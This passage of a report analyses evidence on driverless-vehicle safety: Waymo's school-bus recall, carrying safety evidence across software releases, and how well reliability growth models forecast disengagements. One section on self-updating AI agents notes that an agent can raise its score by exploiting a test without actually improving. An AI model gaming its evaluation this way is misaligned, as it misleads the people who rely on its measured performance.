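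Schools counted every illegal pass, whatever its cause. On 24 November, the federal regulator NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 documented passes in Austin and asked whether the company had implemented a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote to the school district about its updates on 5 November (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). These five don't clearly show whether the updates worked, because the roll-out had only just begun and some cars were still running the old software. The Washington Times (2025) reported that officials in Austin knew of at least three passes after the roll-out ended.

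Austin's total had reached 24 illegal school bus passes by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the first 19 cover about 14 weeks of school from late August, the rate was about 1.4 a week. Allowing three weeks for holidays, the next five came in a little over four weeks of school, or about 1.2 a week. With so few incidents, the true change in the rate could be anything from a 75 percent fall to more than a doubling. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman complains that Waymo had twice promised a fix and the passing continued. The Austin counts support his claim that the passing continued, but they can't show whether it became rarer.

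At least one of the later passes had a different immediate cause. The US transport accident investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

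So Waymo may have removed the fault it found in October without ending the failure. To check whether a repair worked, engineers should count only passes with the original cause. But a child crossing the road is in equal danger whatever the cause, so they should also count all passes. If passes with the original cause fall to zero but the total doesn't, the repair worked and the vehicle still breaks the law.

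NHTSA's November 2026 recall query, which reviews whether the correction was adequate, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator says most of the incidents came after the correction, but this doesn't prove that the correction failed, because the period after it was much longer. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At that rate, Waymo drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone.

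Suppose the later period had five times the mileage of the earlier one. If just over half of the incidents came after the correction, the rate per mile would have fallen by nearly 80 percent. If five sixths did, the rate wouldn't have changed. "Most" is consistent with both, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count isn't public. Miles are also a crude measure of exposure, which depends on how often a car meets a stopped school bus.

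Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which may reflect later corrections. But a citation requires somebody to record the pass and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for the summer for part of that time. Still, several months without a citation are better evidence than the first few weeks after the roll-out. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The similar behaviour doesn't by itself show that the June correction failed. The vehicles could have entered the closed lanes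 because of a second fault, or because the June correction was never meant to cover that kind of closure.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Companies usually believe that a new release is better than the old one. Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have studied how much weight this belief deserves when a system replaces one thought to be worse. In a 2020 study of road testing, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a driverless vehicle.

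As before, the assessor believes with probability θ that the old version meets the engineering goal, ε. The assessor also believes, with probability φ, that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old version's. Suppose the old version has driven m miles and the new one n miles, all without a death, and the claim is that the new version's rate is at most p. The most pessimistic prior consistent with these beliefs has three possibilities:

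- Both versions meet the goal exactly, with weight G = (θ + φ − 1)·exp(−ε(m + n)).
- Both are slightly too dangerous, with weight B = (1 − θ)·exp(−p(m + n)).
- The old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous, with weight W = (1 − φ)·exp(−pn).

The assessor's confidence in the new version is then at least G/(G + B + W). This formula treats the lowest possible death rate as zero, which makes almost no difference here. If θ + φ is 1 or less, this minimum is zero.

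The old miles, m, appear in B but not in W. Driving the old version can make it less likely that both versions are bad, but only miles in the new version can rule out that the update spoiled a good vehicle.

Zhao and colleagues use the same p and ε as before, with θ at 90 percent. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many further miles the new version must drive without a death to reach the same confidence. The researchers give three of the figures, and the figure for a 95 percent belief is calculated from their formula.

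| Belief that the new version is no worse, φ | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the old miles count in full. One percent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 95 percent certainty, the new version needs more miles than the old one did.

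An assessor may discard the old record and start again, needing only 69 million miles, if they can directly justify a 90 percent belief that the new version meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues argue that discarding knowledge may be unwise, and that the 69 million figure depended on a 90 percent belief that the old version met the goal. For the new version, the assessor has stated only that it is probably no worse than the old one, so they would have to make the case for 90 percent again for a vehicle that has just changed.

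More driving before the update helps up to a point. With 99 percent belief and about 93 million old miles instead of 69 million, the new version needs no miles of its own. An extremely long perfect record, which Zhao and colleagues describe as too good to be true, has the opposite effect, because the old version is then more likely to have been almost perfect, and the remaining doubt is mostly that the new one is worse.

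These beliefs are hard to sustain over a series of releases. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release each month covers about 17 million miles on each one, less than the 19 million needed even with 99 percent belief. If the assessor is 99 percent sure of each release and the doubts are independent, they can be only 89 percent sure that none of twelve releases was worse than the one before. Simulated tests and a record of how earlier releases turned out can support the belief. A company's own expectation is weaker support, since Waymo presumably had no reason to think its August 2025 release would make its cars drive past stopped school buses. That release may still have lowered the overall risk of death, and φ refers only to that risk.

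### Starting again after each change

A stricter view is that safety evidence is valid only for the exact configuration tested. Pan and colleagues come close to this for AI systems in general. They want measured results for the configuration in use, and they say evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. The school-bus recall supports their caution, because a change to one part of the software caused a failure in another.

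If the mileage count literally restarted with every software release, however, it would be impossible to show statistically that a frequently updated vehicle rarely kills anyone. Even after 17 million miles without a death, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the fatality rate is about 16 times the human rate. A company could update less often, but its vehicles would then drive longer with known faults.

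Pan and colleagues ask engineers to document each change and retest the parts it affects, which is milder than a complete restart. This works well for a program with separate, well-defined parts. In a retrained network, it is hard to tell which behaviour the change could have affected, so it may be safest to assume that nearly all of it could have changed.

Starting the count again with each release is practical for frequent events. In the invented fleet, the fourth release's own 100,000 miles give a usable but imprecise estimate. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare that an assessor realistically has to carry some evidence forward from earlier releases, and should state how sure they are that each release is no worse than the one before, and why.

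### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Outsiders rarely have the data to compare releases. The federal crash records that Jang used include a software label, but it is the same for nearly all the crashes, so it doesn't distinguish between frequent updates. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by release. Recall reports are more precise about versions, and the school-bus filing gives the dates of the release that introduced the fault and the one that corrected it. The filing doesn't give the miles driven on each release or the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

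Pan and colleagues see the same gap across AI systems. They call for a repository that records each failure with the amount of use, the operating conditions and the software version, and they consider this more urgent than another way of classifying failures.

With such records, an analyst could compare how often the same failures occurred per encounter on the old and new versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the rate had halved over equal distances, they would need about 49 failures before the change and 25 after. At its latest failure rate, the invented fleet would have to drive about 400,000 miles on each version, four times as far as it drove on any release in the log.

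Gradual roll-outs could make the comparison much more convincing. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, some Waymo cars had the school-bus correction and others did not yet have it. If a company chooses at random which cars get a release first, both groups drive in the same cities, weather and weeks of term, so it is hard to explain a difference between them by anything but the release. Twelve days was probably too short to learn much about school buses, and delaying a safety correction to improve an experiment would be hard to justify. Delaying an ordinary release by a few weeks for half of the fleet would do little harm.

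The school-bus release also included other improvements to how the cars behave near stopped buses. Even a perfect experiment on the release would have measured only the combined effect, not whether the correction itself worked. Engineers would have to test the correction separately, for example by replaying the recorded encounters with only that change.

### AI agents that update themselves

Pan and colleagues extend the idea of a release to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. They focus on agents that may change themselves from experience, and propose treating every update such an agent keeps as a repair with its own version number. Engineers would record the configuration before the change, have the new version tested independently, and compare the number of failures, N(t), before and after. They would measure exposure in hours of work or calls to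 other software instead of miles, and a person would have to confirm any consequential change.

The researchers give two reasons not to trust an agent's own evidence that it has improved. An update can damage the agent's existing abilities, as retraining can in a driving system. An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test without getting better at its work.

The proposal would at least produce the records that outsiders lack for driverless vehicles, but frequent updates would leave few failures per version. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and updates itself after every 500. Most versions would never fail. Detecting a halved failure rate would take about 49,000 tasks on one fixed version and as many on the next, but the agent would normally update itself 98 times in the first 49,000. The engineers would have to make it update less often, or compare long series of versions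 instead of judging each repair separately.

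## How well fitted growth curves predict later failures

A forecast depends on premise 5, that repair will continue as the chosen model assumes. An analyst can't test this premise on future miles, but can check how well the model would have forecast the failures already in the log. Researchers have run this check with data from driverless vehicles.

### Two forecasts from the same 100 events

The invented fleet had 40, 28, 20 and 12 events in its four 100,000-mile blocks. The power law through its cumulative counts at 100,000 and 400,000 miles has an exponent of 0.66. The expected count after 500,000 miles is therefore 100 × (5/4)^0.66, or about 116, with about 16 of those events in the fifth block.

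Another analyst might assume that events fall by the same proportion from each block to the next, an exponential decline like the one in Goel and Okumoto's model. To get from 40 to 12 in three steps, each block must have 67 percent as many events as the one before. This gives about 8 events in the fifth block, then 5.4, then 3.6, and the whole series adds up to only about 24 events in all future use. (Fitting the exponential to the cumulative counts instead gives about 9 and 30.)

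On a chart of cumulative events, either curve would look like a good fit, since even the power law is always within 6 events of the data. But over the next 3.6 million miles, the power law predicts about 358 events and the exponential decline about 24.

The fifth block might not show whether the average is 16 events or 8. Suppose it has 12 events. A Poisson process that averages 16 produces 12 or fewer about 20 percent of the time, and one that averages 8 produces 12 or more about 11 percent of the time.

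### Scoring forecasts one step at a time

A good fit is weak evidence that a curve will predict later failures, because the analyst used the same failures to choose the curve and to judge it. In a fairer test, the analyst fits the model to only the earlier failures, say the first 20, and records its forecast of the distance to the next one. The analyst then adds that next failure to the data, refits the model and forecasts again. The thesis *Software reliability prediction a multi modelling approach* describes several checks on the resulting series of forecasts.

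The u-plot checks for consistent bias. Each forecast is a full probability distribution, Fⱼ(t), which is the model's probability that failure j will come within t miles of the previous one. If the failure actually comes after tⱼ miles, the analyst calculates

uⱼ = Fⱼ(tⱼ)

If the forecasts are right, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a plot of the share of values at or below each point should roughly follow the diagonal. If the model is optimistic, failures come sooner than it predicts, so too many u values are small and the plot lies above the diagonal.

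Suppose a model always forecasts an average of 10,000 miles between failures, but the true average is 5,000 and the distances are exponentially distributed. Half of the failures come within about 3,470 miles, but the model gives a probability of only 0.29 that a failure will come that soon. So half of the u values are below 0.29, whereas a correct model would have about 29 percent of them below it.

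The u-plot does not depend on the order of the forecasts, so a model that is too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next can still produce a plot close to the diagonal. A companion check, the y-plot, converts each u to −ln(1 − u) and adds the results in order, so it can reveal errors that change over time.

Neither plot shows which of two models forecasts better overall. A model can be right on average and still be far off each time. The prequential likelihood ratio (the word combines "predictive" and "sequential") compares two models by the probability density each gave in advance to the distance that then occurred:

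PLR = [f_A(t₁)/f_B(t₁)] × [f_A(t₂)/f_B(t₂)] × …

If the product keeps growing, model A is forecasting better than model B. The invented fleet has only block totals, so the table uses the Poisson probability of each block's count. Each forecast comes from a curve through the first block and the latest block known when the forecast was made.

| Block | Actual events | Exponential forecast | Power-law forecast | Ratio so far, exponential to power law |
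|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 14.1 | 20.2 | 9.5 |

After two forecasts, the exponential model leads by 9.5 to 1. If every incident produced three log entries, the lead would be only about 2 to 1. A fifth block with 16 events would favour the power law by about 21 to 1 and put it ahead overall. The thesis reports that in real data, too, the best model often changes as failures accumulate.

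### Correcting a model with its own errors

If a model keeps making the same kind of error, an analyst can use the u-plot to correct its next forecast. This is called recalibration. The analyst joins the steps of the u-plot into a continuous curve, G, and replaces the forecast F(t) with

F*(t) = G(F(t))

In the example of the optimistic model, a long record would give a curve close to G(u) = 1 − (1 − u)². Applying G to the original forecast, 1 − exp(−t/10) with t in thousands of miles, gives 1 − exp(−t/5), which is the true distribution. The predicted median distance to the next failure drops from about 6,900 miles to 3,500.

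With a short record, the u-plot is jagged, and the correction can add more error than it removes. The thesis tested a quick version of recalibration on failures simulated from one model and fitted with another. After 100 failures, recalibration brought the forecast distribution closer to the truth in only 20 percent of cases. In the 5 percent of cases where the u-plot showed significant bias, it helped 67 percent of the time. The thesis still recommends recalibrating every model, but it scores the corrected forecasts against the originals so that the analyst can drop a correction that doesn't help.

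### Why plausible assumptions don't identify the best model

Zhao and colleagues say that believable assumptions have not proved a good guide to choosing a model. Unequal faults and imperfect repair, for instance, are more realistic than equal faults and perfect repair, but assuming them does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Zhao and colleagues also say that no single model has been accurate for every system. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood had already stopped looking for a generally best model in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (1986), and proposed techniques for choosing one for each application.

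The models make assumptions about individual faults, but the data are only distances between failures. Quite different assumptions can produce almost the same curve over the length of a record. For example, a later model by Littlewood, which allows faults of different sizes, becomes Musa and Okumoto's model or Goel and Okumoto's at extreme values of its parameters. A more realistic model may also have more parameters to estimate from the same few failures, so its forecasts can be worse even if it describes faults better.

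All the standard models in the thesis also assume a smooth trend, so none can represent a failure rate that stays level for a year and then starts to fall. However, refitting the models after every failure lets their forecasts adapt gradually.

Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reviews the technical literature and concludes that nobody yet has a model better than a worst-case one for calculating the chance of encountering a fault in an hour of operation. It also suggests that the problem may have no solution. Calculating that chance is harder than forecasting the next of many frequent events, which most work on disengagements tries to do.

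### Merkel's forecasts for Waymo and Cruise

In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) made an early attempt to predict disengagements with growth curves, using California's reports up to 2017. Merkel chose Waymo, which had driven more than 1.4 million test miles in the state, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. No other company had reached 10,000. The software is long obsolete, so the results now matter only as a test of the method.

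Merkel compared Musa and Okumoto's model with the Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve in which testers find failures slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Musa and Okumoto's curve fitted much better. Its standard error, the typical distance between the curve and the data, was about 2.5 for both Waymo and Cruise, while the Gompertz curve's was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise.

The forecasts were less accurate. Merkel fitted the models to the first two thirds of the months and compared their predictions with the remaining months. The fitting procedure found no plausible Gompertz curve. Musa and Okumoto's model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. Merkel considered this surprisingly good given how much the data left out. The errors go in opposite directions, so they don't suggest that the model is always optimistic.

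But the comparison was lenient, because Merkel fitted and judged the curves on cumulative totals, which can hide large errors. The power law, for example, stays close to the invented fleet's totals but overestimates its last block by more than 40 percent. Successive totals also share most of their events, so their errors aren't independent and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Fitting the curves to the first two thirds of the months left a different share of each company's driving to forecast. Waymo drove less in California towards the end of the period and Cruise drove more, so the forecast covered a larger share of Cruise's miles. The confidence interval for Cruise's forecast was particularly wide.

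The model also uses California miles to measure all the work that went into finding and repairing faults. But Waymo was also testing in simulation and on a private track, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which didn't require disengagement reports. Repairs resulting from this other testing would lower the California rate without adding California miles.

Merkel hoped that growth models would let regulators estimate failure rates without the 275 million miles on an unchanged version that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. But Merkel's estimates are of disengagements. Merkel cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues in which Waymo's accidents through 2017 grew in proportion to distance, so the accident rate wasn't falling while disengagements became rarer. Merkel is right that this doesn't rule out an improvement, since there were few accidents, other drivers contributed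 to many of them, and safety drivers had probably prevented others. Still, it leaves no evidence that a forecast of disengagements also predicts accidents.

### Eight models and 528 disengagements

The 2019 study by Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts more strictly, using 51 months of Waymo's California data. The data included only monthly totals, so the researchers estimated the distances between disengagements by placing each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles. They repeated this to see whether the results depended on the placement. After each of the 528 disengagements, the models forecast the median distance to the next one.

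The u-plots showed that most of the eight models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa and Okumoto's model was the best calibrated. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made Musa and Okumoto's slightly more pessimistic. By the prequential likelihood ratio, four of the five models shown in detail were about equally accurate after the 400th disengagement. All four did better than the fifth, Goel and Okumoto's, which remained too optimistic even after recalibration.

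The best estimate of the current median distance between disengagements was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances are exponentially distributed, that corresponds to about 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per thousand miles. Pan and colleagues' data for December 2017 to November 2019, which partly overlap with the data used for the estimate, give an average of 0.083 per thousand miles, so the estimate was reasonable.

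Placing the disengagements at random within each month probably made the task easier, though, because it gives each month a constant rate and independent events, and removes any clusters within the month. The u-plots therefore test whether the models followed the rate from month to month, but provide little evidence of how well the models would predict the real distances between disengagements.

The study has no record of when Waymo updated its software, and the models treat all the updates together as a gradual trend. This can work well on average, but it fails when a single update breaks the trend. Suppose the forecast median is 7,500 miles and an update triples the disengagement rate. The true median drops to 2,500 miles, but the forecast stays at 7,500 until new disengagements occur. Even the first one may not suggest that the rate has changed, because the old forecast gave a 21 percent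 chance of a disengagement within 2,500 miles. Recalibration doesn't help, because it corrects only the errors the model has made before.

For this reason, Zhao and colleagues reject the use Merkel intended. They argue that several hundred accurate forecasts can't give high confidence in the forecast after the latest change, which is the one that matters for safety.

### When the failure rate rises before it falls

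In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) examined Waymo cars with test drivers in San Francisco. They separated the disengagements by reported cause and found a pattern that the usual growth curve can't fit.

For software problems, the researchers followed cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The disengagement rate rose, then dropped considerably after about six months. A power law can only rise, fall or stay level throughout, so it fitted poorly, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't use it to forecast. Standard reliability programs usually don't include the models that can rise and then fall.

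Perception problems, in which a camera, radar or laser sensor fails to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. After about 100 days in service, the rate per day was nearly constant, at about one disengagement every four years for each car. The rate increased when measured against each car's mileage, especially beyond about 18,000 miles.

The cause of the increase is unclear. Mileage is counted separately for each car, so it measures the car's age and not the software's. Sensors might have deteriorated with use, or the cars that had driven furthest might have had harder routes. The researchers had no information about software versions and assumed that the cars in the software analysis all ran the same version and received any updates together. This is plausible for cars that started within a few months of each other, but it can't be checked from the reports.

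Separating failures by cause can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the invented fleet had 6 perception failures in every block, and the remaining events, 34, 22, 14 and 6 in successive blocks, were software failures. The exponential curve fitted to the totals predicts only 24 more events of any kind. If perception failures continued at 6 per block, they alone would reach 24 within four more blocks.

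### Planning tests with a forecast

A forecast can be useful for short-range planning even when it isn't clear which model is right. If the manager of the invented fleet plans for enough engineers to investigate 23 events in the next block, that would be enough about 96 percent of the time under the power law, and almost always under the exponential. If the forecast is wrong, the company loses some time or money and can revise it after the next block.

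Forecasts can also help engineers design an assurance test, which decides whether a vehicle meets a stated requirement. The simplest kind allows no failures. Jäger and colleagues estimate that human ride-hail drivers cause one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 170,054 miles. They calculate that driverless cars would have to drive about 510,000 miles in San Francisco without causing such a crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause them no more often than those drivers. But driverless cars that caused these crashes half as often as the human drivers would still fail this test 78 percent of the time.

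Allowing some failures makes the test fairer to good vehicles, at the cost of more driving. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out such plans using California's disengagement data for 2017 to 2019, mainly Waymo's. A plan sets the number of vehicles, the days of testing and the largest number of disengagements allowed. It balances two risks:

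- The consumer's risk is the probability that the disengagement rate is unacceptably high even though the vehicles passed.
- The producer's risk is the probability that the rate is acceptably low even though they failed.

In the main example, a rate of 0.016 disengagements or more per vehicle per day is unacceptable, and a rate of 0.013 or less is good enough. At 210 miles of driving a day, these limits equal about 0.076 and 0.062 disengagements per thousand miles. One test plan requires 1,302 vehicle-days, such as ten cars for about 130 days each, and allows up to 21 disengagements. The vehicles have a 76 percent chance of passing, with a consumer's risk of 8.6 percent and a producer's risk of 9.9 percent. Allowing 50 disengagements in 2,833 vehicle-days lowers the producer's risk to just under 2 percent.

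The consumer's risk is as low as 8.6 percent mainly because the two years of earlier driving had already made an unacceptable rate unlikely. The published figures imply that the probability of such a rate before the test was between 11 and 30 percent. A fleet with exactly the unacceptable rate of 0.016 would average 20.8 disengagements over the 1,302 vehicle-days and pass the test about 57 percent of the time. If a new release had made the vehicles worse, the earlier data would therefore be misleading, and the test by itself would offer little protection.

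This plan assumes that the vehicles have stopped improving, so testing ten cars for 130 days is equivalent to testing a hundred cars for 13. Zheng and colleagues also have a version in which the vehicles keep improving, so the dates matter. The assessor then relies on the growth curve to predict the failure rate for the whole period that the claim covers, which can be much longer than the test.

### The cause of the fall and a new city

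Accurate forecasts don't show why the failure rate fell. If the invented company had repaired nothing and only reported fewer of its vehicles' mistakes, every model's forecasts and scores would have been the same. If the company kept reporting fewer and fewer mistakes, the forecasts might remain accurate.

They also don't apply to a place where the fleet hasn't driven. The models use only the sequence of failures, with no information about the vehicle or its surroundings, so according to the thesis, their forecasts should be accurate only for continued use in the same environment. If the unchanged fleet in the airport example moved to a new city with similar streets and no freeways, it would have about 44 events in its next 100,000 miles, but the two curves predict 8 and 16.

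Software companies have a similar problem when their software moves from the test laboratory to customers. *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* (2001) proposes adding a calibration factor to a growth model to account for the difference between the two environments. For the invented fleet's move, the power law would need a factor of about 2.8 and the exponential about 5.5, but the company couldn't calculate either from its four block totals. To do that, it would need separate failure rates for city streets and freeways, or some driving in the new city.
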